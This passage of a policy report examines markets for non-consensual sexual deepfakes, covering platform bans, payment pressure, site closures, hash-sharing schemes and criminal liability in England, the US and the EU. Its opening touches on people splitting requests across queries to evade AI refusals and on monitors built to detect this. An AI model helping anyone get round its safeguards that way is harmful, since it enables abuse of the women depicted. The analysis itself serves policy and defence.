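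The model-sharing sites are a closer match to a divided task. Someone who uploads a likeness model for a fan page may have as little information about its later use as an AI model has about the task behind a single query. But the uploader and the later abuser have no common plan and may never have communicated. Brown, Bhargav and colleagues' monitor looks for traces of a shared goal, and an innocent upload would contain none.

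The contributions do share a target, so a site could group uploads and requests by the person they depict instead of by account or wording. This would produce thousands of innocent matches for a famous actress, but a model file of the regional radio presenter from one stranger and a request for her from another would be unusual enough to review. None of the monitoring studies tested this. Grouping by person would probably require the site to run face recognition on everyone whose picture it receives, including the presenter, who never agreed to it. It would also miss a commission where the only evidence is one photograph in a private message.

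A sexual fake also differs from many divided tasks because a generator has to produce the finished image or video. When someone divides a research problem, by contrast, the harmful whole may exist only in that person's notes. If a company runs the generator that produces the fake, it can examine the result without knowing anything about the earlier steps.

People may also have little reason to divide queries when a generator accepts the whole request, as most of the Hugging Face tools that AI Forensics tested did, or when they can run an open-weight model at home. A company whose generator still accepts such requests would gain more from checking each instruction and image than from building a monitor for divided queries.

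Account records could be more useful against people who make many fakes. If someone as active as the busiest operators on the 4chan board used a hosted generator, the account might contain photographs of dozens of women and repeated refusals. The records would show this pattern even if each request alone left some doubt. They would be of little use against a man who uploads one photograph of the presenter and never returns.

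It is unclear how often people in request markets divide their queries to avoid a refusal, because the market studies had no access to queries and the monitoring studies used mostly simulated tasks. An AI company could investigate this by examining any queries it still has from accounts already linked to a request market, for example through a complaint or a court case.

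## What happened when hosts, payment firms and prosecutors acted

A company can disrupt a request market without detecting each commission by withdrawing something that many commissions depend on, such as computing power, file hosting, card payments or a web address. Companies and prosecutors have done this several times since 2022. It is usually clear what they cut off, but harder to tell whether fewer people were abused afterwards, because users who lose one tool or site may move to another.

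In May 2022, Google banned deepfake training on Colab, a service that lets people run programs on Google's computers through a web browser. People who did not own a powerful computer had used Colab to train face-swapping tools. Some users got round the ban, and MrDeepFakes kept growing, with more than three times as many public requests by late 2023 as in 2021. But a few hundred prolific uploaders made most of the site's videos, and they probably had their own equipment. The site's growth is therefore weak evidence of how the ban affected beginners, whom it was most likely to stop.

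### Payment pressure on Civitai

Civitai had more to lose than an anonymous forum because it had venture capital investors and sold its virtual currency for real money, which required companies willing to process card payments. When it banned likeness models in May 2025, it cited pressure from payment processors and new laws in the United States and Europe, 404 Media reported. Its processor still withdrew, and Civitai paused card payments on 23 May and turned to cryptocurrency, according to *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks*.

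The effect on the site itself was large. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* cites data from Wagner and Cetinic showing that Civitai deleted at least 50,000 likeness models. Hawkins and colleagues had earlier counted only 34,439 there, perhaps because users uploaded more afterward or because some models lacked the tag used for the count. Medeiros and colleagues, whose paper appeared in November 2026, treat the ban as still in force.

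It is unclear how much of this was due to the payment firms, because Civitai was also responding to new laws and bad publicity. Payment firms would have less influence over the other markets, because MrDeepFakes took Bitcoin and most exchanges on the 4chan request board are free. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro cite earlier research in which sites and creators who lost payment services found other income, for example from less reputable advertisers or payments made elsewhere.

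Payment pressure can also affect people who have done nothing wrong. A processor that wants to avoid a scandal has little reason to distinguish a model an adult performer made of herself from one a stranger made of the radio presenter, and neither maker can appeal to the processor.

### The models that reappeared

Civitai gave uploaders what it called "a short period of time" before it removed their models. Some users had started saving copies earlier that month, when the site first announced changes under pressure from payment firms, and they saved them faster after the ban. They organised the work in a group chat with hundreds of members and uploaded the copies to Hugging Face.

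404 Media found more than 5,000 of the deleted models there by comparing Wagner and Cetinic's list with records kept by the people making the copies. A later version of Wagner and Cetinic's paper gives a similar figure, but it comes from 404 Media and is not an independent count.

If Civitai deleted 50,000 models, the 5,000 found on Hugging Face were about a tenth of them. The true share was probably higher, because the group was still uploading files and the reporter could find only copies the group had recorded. Even so, this suggests that most of the deleted models had not reappeared there by then. Some would have survived on private computers, since the average likeness model in the Oxford count had more than 400 downloads. Removing the files without notice would have given people less time to save them, but would not have affected copies they had already downloaded.

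The uploaders gave the model files uninformative names, so searching Hugging Face for a celebrity would not turn them up. This hid the models from casual users as well as moderators. On Civitai, by contrast, anyone could look up a name and see sample pictures.

Civitai identified each model by a cryptographic hash, a short string of characters calculated from the file's contents, which does not change when the file is renamed. Hugging Face could therefore have recognised exact copies of the deleted models despite their new names by checking its files against a list of those models' hashes, without working out whose face each one reproduced. This check would have missed altered copies and any model made after the ban.

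Hugging Face would still have needed a reason under its own rules to remove the matches. Its policy prohibited sexual content created without explicit consent, but 404 Media found no explicit ban on likeness models. A few of the copied models had plausible lawful uses, including two that could be used to mock a head of state, but the vast majority depicted female celebrities. Hugging Face did not answer the reporter's questions about whether it would moderate the copied models.

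### What Civitai's ban changed on 4chan

Medeiros and colleagues counted how often people in one long-running 4chan discussion mentioned resources such as model files, file-sharing services and written instructions for generators. Mentions rose briefly in July and August 2025, about two months after Civitai's ban. The researchers suggest that some sharing may have moved from Civitai to 4chan.

Their data cannot test this well. They start on 9 June 2025, after the ban, so there is no pre-ban level to compare against. June also has only 22 days of data, so the monthly total would have risen by about 40% in July even if people had mentioned resources at a constant daily rate. The count covers 16 kinds of resource, several of them unrelated to copying a particular face. The rise may have been a delayed reaction to the ban, but it could also have followed the release of a popular new generator.

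One post from that July is more direct evidence. A user wrote that members had needed to make new celebrity models privately since the ban, and that models of two women could not be found. The ban had therefore made some models harder to get, at least for this person. But in early 2026, Cui and colleagues still found 864 sexual likeness models through links on the 4chan request board and in its guides. Regular users of these boards seem to have kept access to plenty of models, while people who only knew how to browse Civitai probably lost more of theirs.

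Civitai's policy shows that a host can remove large numbers of files. Medeiros and colleagues go further, arguing that it shows a host can act effectively and that researchers can measure the result. However, nobody has published a count of requests on Civitai after the ban, and the 4chan data do not show whether people made fewer fakes.

The same study documents a clearer change on Reddit. Until October 2025, one commercial app for making sexual fakes received far more mentions than its competitors in the forums the researchers followed. That month, the company changed its terms to let it end its rewards programme and take back credits. Promotion of the app then fell sharply, and most later mentions were complaints about lost credits. The timing is good evidence that people had been promoting the app for the rewards. They may have kept using such apps, and some users moved to alternatives.

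### The closure of MrDeepFakes

MrDeepFakes closed in May 2025 after a service provider withdrew. The closure removed its videos, guides and public request threads, and its sellers lost their verified badges. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro tested whether activity then rose on 4chan and two forums that they call Website A and Website B to avoid publicising them.

A simple comparison of activity before and after the closure would be misleading if all kinds of pornography were becoming more popular on these sites. The researchers therefore used a method called synthetic control. For each section devoted to sexual fakes, they combined other sections of the same site into a forecast:

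difference in week t = yₜ − (w₁x₁ₜ + w₂x₂ₜ + … + wₙxₙₜ)

Here yₜ is the number of posts in the section of interest, and each x is the number in a comparison section. The weights, w, add up to 1, and the researchers chose them so that the weighted sum of the comparison sections followed the section of interest as closely as possible before 28 April 2025, the day the House of Representatives passed the Take It Down Act and a week before MrDeepFakes closed.

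Suppose the best match was 60% of one section and 40% of another. If those sections have 1,000 and 500 posts in a later week, the forecast for the section of interest is 800. If that section actually has 1,100 posts, the difference is 300.

The researchers then repeated the calculation for each comparison section, as if it had been the one affected. They ranked all 27 sections by how much worse the forecasts became after April. If nothing unusual had happened to the section of interest, it would have had a 1 in 27 chance of ranking first.

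| Section | Average weekly difference after 28 April | Rank |
|---|---|---|
| 4chan's adult request board, posts | +3,294 | 1st of 10 |
| Website A's deepfake section, posts | +737 | 1st of 27 |
| Website A's deepfake section, newly active contributors | +111 | 1st of 27 |
| Website B's "AI-generated" category, posts | +103 | 1st of 51 |
| Website B's "AI-generated" category, newly active contributors | +11 | 1st of 56 |
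| Website B's "Fakes" category, posts | +17 | 23rd of 43 |
| Website B's "Celebrities" category, posts | −65 | 8th of 48 |

None of the three sites shows a lasting fall in activity that could be attributed to the new law or the closure. This is the study's best-supported result, and it counts against the hope that closing the best-known site would discourage people elsewhere. The researchers go further and conclude that the two events together increased activity and mainly moved it between sites.

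### Did users move to other sites?

The deepfake section of Website A is the most likely place for MrDeepFakes members to have gone, because it too accepts only fakes of people who are well known by its own criteria. But activity there began to exceed the forecast in mid-March, several weeks before MrDeepFakes closed. Members may have anticipated the American law, or reacted to a British deadline that month for sites to assess the risk of illegal content. When the researchers moved the start date back to that deadline, the average difference from the forecast was about the same, at 763 posts a week.

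The increase also seems too large to have come only from MrDeepFakes' uploaders. An extra 111 newly active contributors a week for 23 weeks comes to about 2,550, but only 1,880 people had uploaded a video to MrDeepFakes by late 2023. The comparison is rough because anyone who had not posted for two months counted as newly active, so one person could be counted twice. People who had only watched videos on MrDeepFakes might also have started posting on Website A.

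The rise on 4chan was larger, but it is less clear that the same people were involved. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro read the text of 1,000 opening posts from threads on its adult request board, and 86.1% asked for AI-made sexual fakes. Most of these requests seemed to concern private individuals, often described as girlfriends, wives, colleagues or classmates. MrDeepFakes did not allow fakes of private individuals, so many of these requesters would have had to go elsewhere even if it had stayed open.

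The 4chan result is also weaker statistically. With only ten sections in the comparison, any given section would rank first by chance one time in ten. An outage took 4chan offline from 14 to 25 April, just before the study's start date, and posting took until about 19 May to recover. The request board stayed above its forecast after that, but the outage makes it harder to tell when the rise began.

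The rise on Website B was in a category for all AI-generated content, some of which may not depict real people. The site had only recently introduced this category, so some growth would be expected as more people used it. The "Fakes" category, which is for images altered to look like someone else, is closer to the abuse this report covers and showed no unusual change.

Image and video generators were improving quickly in 2025, which would have increased posting about AI-made fakes on all three sites even without a new law or a closure. The comparison sections, such as those for vintage or amateur pornography, would have been much less affected. The method therefore cannot separate the effect of the closure from that of better tools. Nor can it separate the effects of the closure and the law, which came a week apart.

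Some displacement is still likely. Many members of Reddit's banned deepfake forum moved to MrDeepFakes in 2018. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro also cite research on two large American sites for sex advertisements that closed the same year, after Congress passed laws against online sex trafficking. Within months, advertisements and visits increased on foreign sites. But to show that MrDeepFakes members moved in 2025, researchers would need to find the same usernames, contact details or distinctive videos on the new sites, and this study did not trace anyone.

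The same problem applies to the finding that 74.9% of Fiverr's sellers of sexual AI content joined in 2025. Fiverr's moderation could produce that pattern without any migration. If Fiverr regularly bans people who sell prohibited content, most of the remaining sellers will have joined recently. A jump in new accounts just after May 2025 would be better evidence of migration than a total for the whole year.

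The closure may also have had benefits that the study could not detect, because the study counted posts and contributors but not viewers. MrDeepFakes had been the top search result for celebrity sexual deepfakes, whereas Website A hides its deepfake section from people without an account, so some casual viewers may never have moved there. Others could easily have found a substitute. *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole* notes that search engines still lead people directly to sexual fakes and to apps for making them.

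### Hugging Face in July 2026

A year after the Civitai models reappeared on Hugging Face, AI Forensics' *Unmoderated by Design* (2026) examined image-editing tools that run on the site itself. Seven out of nine produced a fake nude on request. The researchers also created their own tools, which is presumably how they could monitor what people asked for.

Of the monitored sexual requests, 83% were for undressing or otherwise sexualising a person, which works out at about 61% of all requests. Women were the targets in 95% of cases and minors in 6.7%, but it is unclear from the organisation's summary which group of requests these two percentages describe.

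These results show why removing the Civitai models from Hugging Face would have had a limited effect, but not whether the models are still there. An editing tool can work from one photograph, so a man who wanted a fake of the presenter would not need a model of her face. Hugging Face already prohibited non-consensual intimate images, so a new rule against them would have made little difference without checks on the tools.

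AI Forensics shared its findings with Hugging Face before publishing them. Loupia reports that France's High Commissioner for Children referred the matter to the European Commission, the French media regulator and the police service that receives reports of illegal online content. The effect of this pressure is easier to evaluate than that of Civitai's ban, because the same test can be repeated on the same tools.

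### The New York seizures

On 14 September 2026, the Manhattan District Attorney's Office announced that it had taken over the web addresses of 12 sites that published and sold sexual deepfakes. According to *Manhattan D.A.’s Office Seizes Domains Of 12 Illegal Websites* (2026), the sites depicted about 1,200 people, most of them women in public life, and prosecutors acted under a court order. The office calls this the largest known seizure of AI-generated celebrity deepfake sites.

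Lane (2026), in *Manhattan DA seizes 12 deepfake porn sites*, reports that the case began with a complaint from one woman who had learned that images of her were on one of the sites. The seizures therefore depended on one target finding a fake and being willing to report it. They may help about 1,200 people, many of whom may not have known about the images.

Taking over a site's address stops people from using that address to reach it, but does not delete the videos or prevent the operators from reopening under a new name. The Manhattan District Attorney's Office says it will keep monitoring the sites for this reason. Website A already had several addresses registered through different companies, so losing one might only inconvenience its users.

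Prosecutors had charged nobody when they announced the seizures, and the District Attorney acknowledged that many similar sites were still operating. He called the people who host the content an important starting point, according to Lane. A hosting company can take both a site's files and its address offline, but the operators can restore the files elsewhere if they have a copy. It is too early to know how much the seizures reduced the trade. Checking whether the same videos return under new addresses, and how many visitors they attract, would be a useful test.

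### Sharing image fingerprints and account signals

Companies can make it harder to move material between sites by telling one another what they have removed. For images, they usually share perceptual hashes, which work differently from the cryptographic hashes that Civitai used for model files. A cryptographic hash changes completely if anyone alters the file at all. A perceptual hash describes the broad visual pattern of a picture, so a resized or slightly edited copy has a similar hash. Two pictures match if:

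d(h₁, h₂) ≤ t

Here h₁ and h₂ are the two hashes, d is the number of positions at which they differ, and t is the largest difference the company accepts. One common type of hash has 256 positions, each a zero or a one. A resized copy might differ from the original at ten of them, while two unrelated pictures would typically differ at about half.

StopNCII, a free service run by the British charity SWGfL, uses this method for intimate images of adults, including synthetic ones. An adult who has a copy of the image selects it on a phone or computer, which calculates the hash. Only the hash leaves the device, so nobody at the charity has to see the picture. Participating companies then check their own sites for matches and decide whether to remove them. Microsoft reported in September 2024 that it had used the service's hashes to act on almost 269,000 images in Bing's search results. That total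 includes real and synthetic images, and there is no estimate of how many others Bing missed.

If the presenter found the fake of her and registered it, participating sites could recognise copies of it. But the operator could use the same photograph to make another fake with a different pose and background. The new fake would harm her in the same way, but its visual pattern, and therefore its hash, would be different. Accepting larger differences between hashes would not solve this, because the new fake may be no more similar to the old one than an unrelated picture is. Sites would start to block other people's photographs before they reliably caught new fakes of her.

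Hashes therefore work best against material that is repeatedly reposted, such as the videos once on MrDeepFakes. They do little against a commission made to order and delivered privately, which the target may not know about and cannot register without a copy. They also depend on companies choosing to take part, and the operators of a site that exists to share sexual fakes have little reason to. Removal requests are also of limited use on 4chan, where, as Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro point out, a post may disappear within days, before anyone has dealt with the request. By then, other users may have saved the image.

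Sharing account information can reveal connections that images would not. In 2023 the Tech Coalition, an industry group that works against online child sexual exploitation, launched Lantern, a programme through which companies share signals such as usernames, email addresses and hashes connected with violations of their child-safety rules. A signal is not proof, and each company that receives one has to investigate under its own rules before acting. In the pilot, the file-hosting company Mega shared web addresses of material it had removed. Meta used them to start an investigation that led it to remove more than 10,000 Facebook and Instagram accounts, profiles and pages.

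This approach suits work that people divide among platforms. Mega had evidence about files and Meta about accounts, and combining the two led to people neither company might have found alone. But Lantern covers only the sexual exploitation of children, so a request for a fake of the adult radio presenter would fall outside it.

A similar programme for adults could help with sellers who use the same contact details in several places. If Fiverr banned someone for making sexual fakes of real people, it could send those details to a messaging service or payment company, which could check for the same activity. Fiverr would have to share only confirmed cases of abuse, because if it also shared the names of everyone who had broken its adult-content rules, a performer who sold lawful images of herself could lose accounts on sites that allow her work.

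## Which contributors the law reaches

Countries punish different acts, so the same contributor can commit an offence in one country but not in another. A man in England commits an offence as soon as he posts a request for a sexual fake of a radio presenter. In the United States, he probably commits no federal offence unless he publishes the fake, threatens to publish it or helps someone else to publish it.

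The table covers fakes of adults. Sexual images of children come under separate, generally stricter laws. The last column combines a 2026 amendment to the EU's AI Act with a 2024 directive on violence against women, which requires member states to criminalise certain acts by June 2027.

| Role | England and Wales | United States (federal law) | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requester | Guilty even if nobody makes the fake | No offence of requesting | No duty on states to criminalise requests |
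| Data gatherer | Liable for knowingly helping someone make the fake | Liable for knowingly helping someone publish it | Liable for helping someone make and publish it |
| Maker of a likeness model | Guilty if the file's apparent use is making intimate images | As for a data gatherer | As for a data gatherer; the AI Act ban probably does not cover a file on its own |
| Generator operator | Guilty of creating the fake, even in private | Guilty if they publish it | Guilty if they make it and then publish it |
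| Marketplace or host | Must remove tools it knows about | Must remove reported images within 48 hours | Must not offer a generator without adequate safeguards |

### Requesters

Part 7 of the UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 created separate offences of making and requesting a sexual fake of an adult. *The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 (Commencement No. 5) Regulations 2026* brought both into force on 6 February 2026. The offences apply only in England and Wales, but SWGfL reports that the Scottish and Northern Irish governments are considering similar laws.

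A person commits the request offence by intentionally asking for a realistic fake when the target does not consent to the request and the requester does not reasonably believe that she does. The offence applies even if nobody makes the image. It also does not matter where the people who receive the request are, so the requester cannot avoid the offence by using an American forum.

The definition of a request suits these markets well because it covers a private message to one seller, a post that anybody can answer, and an act that amounts to accepting an offer. Someone who posts only a photograph in a 4chan thread where an operator has promised fakes could therefore be making a request, as could a buyer who orders from a gig. Someone who joins another person's request to ask for a particular detail also commits an offence. Consent must also match the way the request is made, so a woman who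 lets her partner approach one artist has not consented to a public post.

However, the offence covers only requests for intimate images. If the man offers a bounty for a "safe for work" model of the presenter, he has asked for a file, so he does not commit the offence, whatever he plans to do with the model. He commits the creation offence only when he uses it to make a sexual fake.

The maximum sentence for requesting or creating a fake is six months in prison, or 51 weeks if an older sentencing reform comes into force. Prosecutors usually have six months to bring a case this minor, but here they have up to three years from the offence, provided they act within six months of having enough evidence. The longer limit helps targets who find out late. A defendant who proves a reasonable excuse is not guilty.

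American federal law is narrower. The *TAKE IT DOWN Act* (U.S. Congress, 2025) makes it a crime to knowingly publish intimate images without consent, or to threaten to. Requesting a fake, making one in private or simply keeping one is not an offence under the Act. But a requester who threatens to publish a fake of an adult in order to intimidate or extort her faces up to 18 months in prison.

The EU directive also focuses on publication. Member states must criminalise creating a sexual fake and then making it available to the public, if this is likely to cause the target serious harm. They can also punish requests or private creation, so the law will probably still differ between countries.

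### Generator operators

In England and Wales, an operator who makes a sexual fake without consent is guilty even if nobody else sees it. A court deciding whether the operator reasonably believed the target had consented must consider any steps the operator took to find out. An operator who relied on a customer's word that his partner had agreed would have a weak defence. Sending the fake to the customer is a separate sharing offence, in force since 2024.

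An American prosecutor must prove more. The fake must look authentic to a reasonable person, which rules out crude ones. The operator must have published it knowingly and without the target's consent. What it depicts must not be a matter of public concern or something she had voluntarily exposed in a public or commercial setting. The operator must also have intended to harm her or have harmed her, for example psychologically or financially. The maximum sentence is two years.

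An operator who posts such a fake on 4chan has clearly published it. It is less clear whether a seller who sends one privately to a customer has published it, because the Act's criminal provisions do not define "publish". A volunteer who works in a public thread may therefore be easier to convict than someone who makes a living from private commissions.

The first person sentenced under the Take It Down Act, an Ohio man, received 15 years in September 2026, according to Cole's *First ‘Take It Down Act’ Sentencing Puts Man Behind Bars* (2026). He had also pleaded guilty to cyberstalking and to producing obscene depictions of child sexual abuse, so his sentence is a poor guide to what someone would receive for publishing a fake of one adult. The first person sentenced under Australia's federal deepfake law, who had made and shared sexual images of a teenage girl, avoided prison, according to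 IBTimes UK's *Australian Man Who Made Deepfake Porn of Teenage Girl Avoids Jail* (2026).

Both men made and distributed the images themselves. There seem to be no widely reported prosecutions of people who only requested a fake or only supplied photographs or a model for one. Some such prosecutions may have gone unnoticed, because the English request offence is ten months old and magistrates' courts, which hear these cases, get little press coverage. Companies have brought civil cases against people in other roles. Microsoft sued the suppliers and users of Storm-2139, and xAI, the developer of Grok, has begun suing users it accuses of evading Grok's safeguards.

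### Photographs and proof of knowledge

None of these laws makes it an offence just to collect ordinary photographs of the presenter. A data gatherer becomes liable by helping someone else commit an offence or by agreeing to take part in one.

English law can treat someone who gathers photographs for a fake as an accomplice if somebody makes the fake, provided the gatherer intended to help and knew the essential facts. Prosecutors can use the Serious Crime Act 2007 even if nobody makes the fake, but they must prove that the gatherer intended to assist the offence, or believed that someone would commit it and that the photographs would help. A gatherer who agrees with others to produce a fake may also be guilty of conspiracy, whether or not they finish it.

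When Parliament created the request offence, it limited the 2007 Act's use against people who help somebody make a request. They can be convicted under that Act only if they intended to help, not if they merely believed they were helping. Parliament made no such exception for the creation offence, so a person who answers a request with photographs could still be liable if they believed they were helping, even without intending to.

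American law also punishes people who aid a federal crime or conspire to commit one, but the crime under the Take It Down Act is publishing the fake. Someone who gathered photographs for a fake that the requester meant to keep private has only helped to make it. The EU directive also requires states to punish aiding and abetting, but the main offence is incomplete until someone makes the fake public.

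Knowledge is hard to prove because the photographs contain no evidence of it. Suppose the police find the same 50 clothed pictures of the presenter in three people's accounts. One person posted them directly under the request for a sexual fake. Another sent them to a stranger who said he wanted to paint her portrait. The third put them on a fan page, and an operator copied them without asking. Only the first is clearly guilty. To tell the three apart, the police need the thread, private messages, payments or a record of earlier commissions. On 4chan, they also have to prove who was behind the anonymous post.

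The maker of a "safe for work" likeness model has an even better defence, since the site's own label suggests an innocent purpose. The maker may suspect that one of several hundred downloaders will misuse the file, but suspecting that a crime might happen is different from believing that it will. Willful ignorance is a weaker excuse, because American courts can treat people as knowing a fact if they thought it highly probable and deliberately avoided confirming it. A seller who told customers never to explain what a model was for might be treated this way.

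### Likeness models and other tools

Section 99 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* makes it easier to prosecute people who supply tools. Since 29 June 2026, it has been an offence in England and Wales to make, adapt, supply or offer something for use in creating sexual fakes. This can be a program, a service or information in electronic form, and it only has to help someone create a fake. The maximum sentence is three years, six times the current maximum for creating a fake.

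Prosecutors must show that a reasonable person, taking account of all the circumstances, would think the supplier had made or supplied the thing for that use. They do not have to prove what the supplier believed. A likeness model posted in reply to a request for a sexual fake would probably meet this test. A faceset or written guide posted in the same thread might too, although the courts would have to decide how far "facilitating" extends.

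The model of the presenter in her winter coat is a harder case. If everything on the page suggests a fan's portrait project, a reasonable person may see no other purpose for it. Prosecutors no longer need to show what the maker was thinking, but they still need evidence from outside the file.

The offence does not cover merely possessing such a model, unlike a separate offence in *Child sexual abuse image-generators*, another section of the same Act. That section was not yet in force in July 2026.

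The Take It Down Act does not make it an offence to supply tools. Some states have gone further than federal law. Cole notes that several have criminalised AI-generated intimate images made without consent. Minnesota has tried to ban the tools. Its law took effect on 1 August 2026 and prohibits website operators, software developers and others from letting users create a realistic image that shows an identifiable person's intimate body parts when the original photograph did not. On 2 October, a federal appeals court put the law on hold while xAI challenges it, according to MPR News' *U.S. appeals court blocks Minnesota law barring 'nudified' photos in XAI lawsuit* (2026).

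In the EU, the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) added a ban on AI systems that generate realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their explicit consent. The law firm Abreu Advogados gives its start date as 2 December 2026. A supplier breaks the rule in either of two situations:

- The system is intended to produce such images.
- Users can foreseeably and repeatedly get such images from it without significant technical changes, and it lacks adequate safeguards.

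Suppliers of tools like the ones that failed AI Forensics' test on Hugging Face now have a serious legal problem in the EU. But the ban probably does not cover a likeness model offered as a separate file, such as a LoRA, because the AI Act treats a model as a component that becomes a system only when someone adds other parts, such as a user interface. The person who builds the LoRA into an app could be liable.

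The ban also applies to people who use a system to make these images, but the Act's definition of a "deployer" excludes personal, non-professional use. A seller on Fiverr could therefore be covered, while a volunteer on 4chan would probably be subject only to national criminal law.

### Marketplaces and model hosts

Since 19 May 2026, the Take It Down Act has required covered platforms to run a process for reporting intimate images (National Law Review, 2026). The target, or someone authorised to act for her, must sign the report, identify the image, give contact details and state in good faith that it is non-consensual. The platform then has 48 hours to remove the image and must make reasonable efforts to remove any identical copies it knows about. The Federal Trade Commission enforces these requirements.

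If the presenter found the fake on 4chan, she could use this process to remove it, but not the request, the clothed photographs or the model of her face, because the process applies only to intimate images.

It is also uncertain which markets have this duty. Nelson Mullins (2025), an American law firm, quotes the main definition of a covered platform as a service that "primarily provides a forum for user-generated content". This definition fits 4chan and probably Civitai, but Fiverr could argue that it primarily sells services.

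English law treats hosts differently. A site that stores a user's file does not commit the tool offence if it did not know that the file was, or contained, a generator of intimate images, and removed it promptly once it found out. This protects companies that could not reasonably inspect every upload, but it also gives them a reason not to look. A host that began scanning for likeness models might find thousands of suspicious files and have to decide quickly what to do with each.

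Other British rules are meant to push platforms to look for abusive content. In *Letter from Lord Hanson and Baroness Levitt to Lord Davies* (2026), Hanson and Levitt announced that the government would make creating and requesting fakes "priority offences" under the Online Safety Act. Platforms must take measures to keep users from encountering content that amounts to such an offence. If this applies to request threads, a forum would have to look for them without waiting for a target to complain. In April 2026, the House of Lords also debated a duty to take down intimate images that users report, according to Parallel Parliament's *Crime and Policing Bill Debate* (2026).

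### The dispute over liability for tools

Medeiros and colleagues argue that legislators have concentrated on people who share fakes and have not deterred those who supply the resources. They point out that American law exempts requesters, teachers and tool developers, even though the forums depend on them. Some forum users knew about these exemptions. The researchers recommend extending liability to these groups and making the rules similar across countries, because people in places with weak laws can supply everyone else.

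This describes American federal law well, but it is less accurate for England and Wales, where the request and tool offences came into force after data collection ended in November 2025. In August 2025, one British user wrote that AI pornography of celebrities was still legal. Sharing it was already illegal, and making or requesting it has been illegal since February 2026.

It is uncertain whether wider liability would deter many people. When a user asked in October 2025 whether the new American law had led to arrests over posts, another answered that it had not. This suggests that some users care at least as much about enforcement as about what a law covers. An anonymous supplier in another country may have little to fear from either law. The English tool offence applies to British nationals and companies abroad, but most people supplying these forums are probably neither.

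Critics of the tool bans object mainly to their breadth. According to TechSpot, xAI argues that Minnesota's law restricts speech too broadly and could cover harmless pictures of shirtless men or people in swimwear. The company calculated that a business whose users made 100,000 prohibited images could owe $50 billion, at $500,000 per image. A penalty that large could lead a cautious company to block all edits of people's bodies, including lawful ones. Masnick (2026), in *The Worst Person You Know Just Filed A Good First Amendment Lawsuit*, condemns both Grok and "nudify" apps but thinks the law is badly drafted and clearly unconstitutional.

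Minnesota has a strong reason to act, and its law passed by 197 votes to one. In September, the district court noted that xAI did not dispute the state's interest in curbing these images (Minnesota Attorney General's Office, *Judge again denies X.AI’s attempt to block Minnesota’s AI nudification ban*, 2026). The judge refused to suspend the law because xAI had not shown that it would suffer irreparable harm and had waited almost three months to sue. Neither that ruling nor the appeals court's temporary order settles whether the law is constitutional.

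The English offence creates a different problem for lawful adult content. Hanson and Levitt wrote that it would cover every intimate-image generator, whether people used it with or without consent. An adult performer who makes a likeness model of herself for sexual images therefore appears to fall within the offence's wording. She can defend herself by proving that she took all reasonable steps to prevent non-consensual use, which should be easy if she keeps the file private. A company that sells such models to many performers would find this harder to prove, and would have to do so in court after a prosecution had begun.

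Removal duties can also affect lawful work. The Take It Down Act protects a platform that removes an image in good faith, even if the image turns out to be lawful. Someone who wants to damage a performer's business could file false reports, and the platform would risk little by accepting them. Cole reports that advocates for online speech have warned about this misuse.

In England, the tool offence has defences for people working to prevent, detect or investigate crime, and for those helping the communications regulator, Ofcom, with online safety, but it has no general defence for academic research. A team that built a generator to test a detector could argue that its work helped to prevent crime, but a university's lawyers might not want to rely on that argument.

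Open-weight models are the hardest case. Before the EU adopted its ban, the German non-profit AlgorithmWatch (2026) argued that developers should not be liable when others misuse their systems, provided they take appropriate precautions and the systems do not explicitly facilitate these fakes. The final rule partly reflects this argument, since it prohibits a system not intended for such images only if its safeguards are inadequate. The digital rights network EDRi accepts in its *AI Omnibus analysis* (2026) that the harms are real but says legislators rushed the ban through the wrong process. EDRi also points out that companies can still export systems that are prohibited in the EU.

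The EU and English rules make liability depend partly on what a supplier did to prevent abuse. This test makes sense for a company that runs its own generator and can correct its mistakes. The developer of an open-weight model has to take precautions before release, such as removing sexual images from the training data, but users may later undo them with an add-on file. If courts decide that reasonable steps include withholding any model that users could adapt in this way, few general image models would be safe to publish. Accepting a warning in the licence as enough would mean the rules have almost no effect on the models behind most of the videos on the 4chan board.
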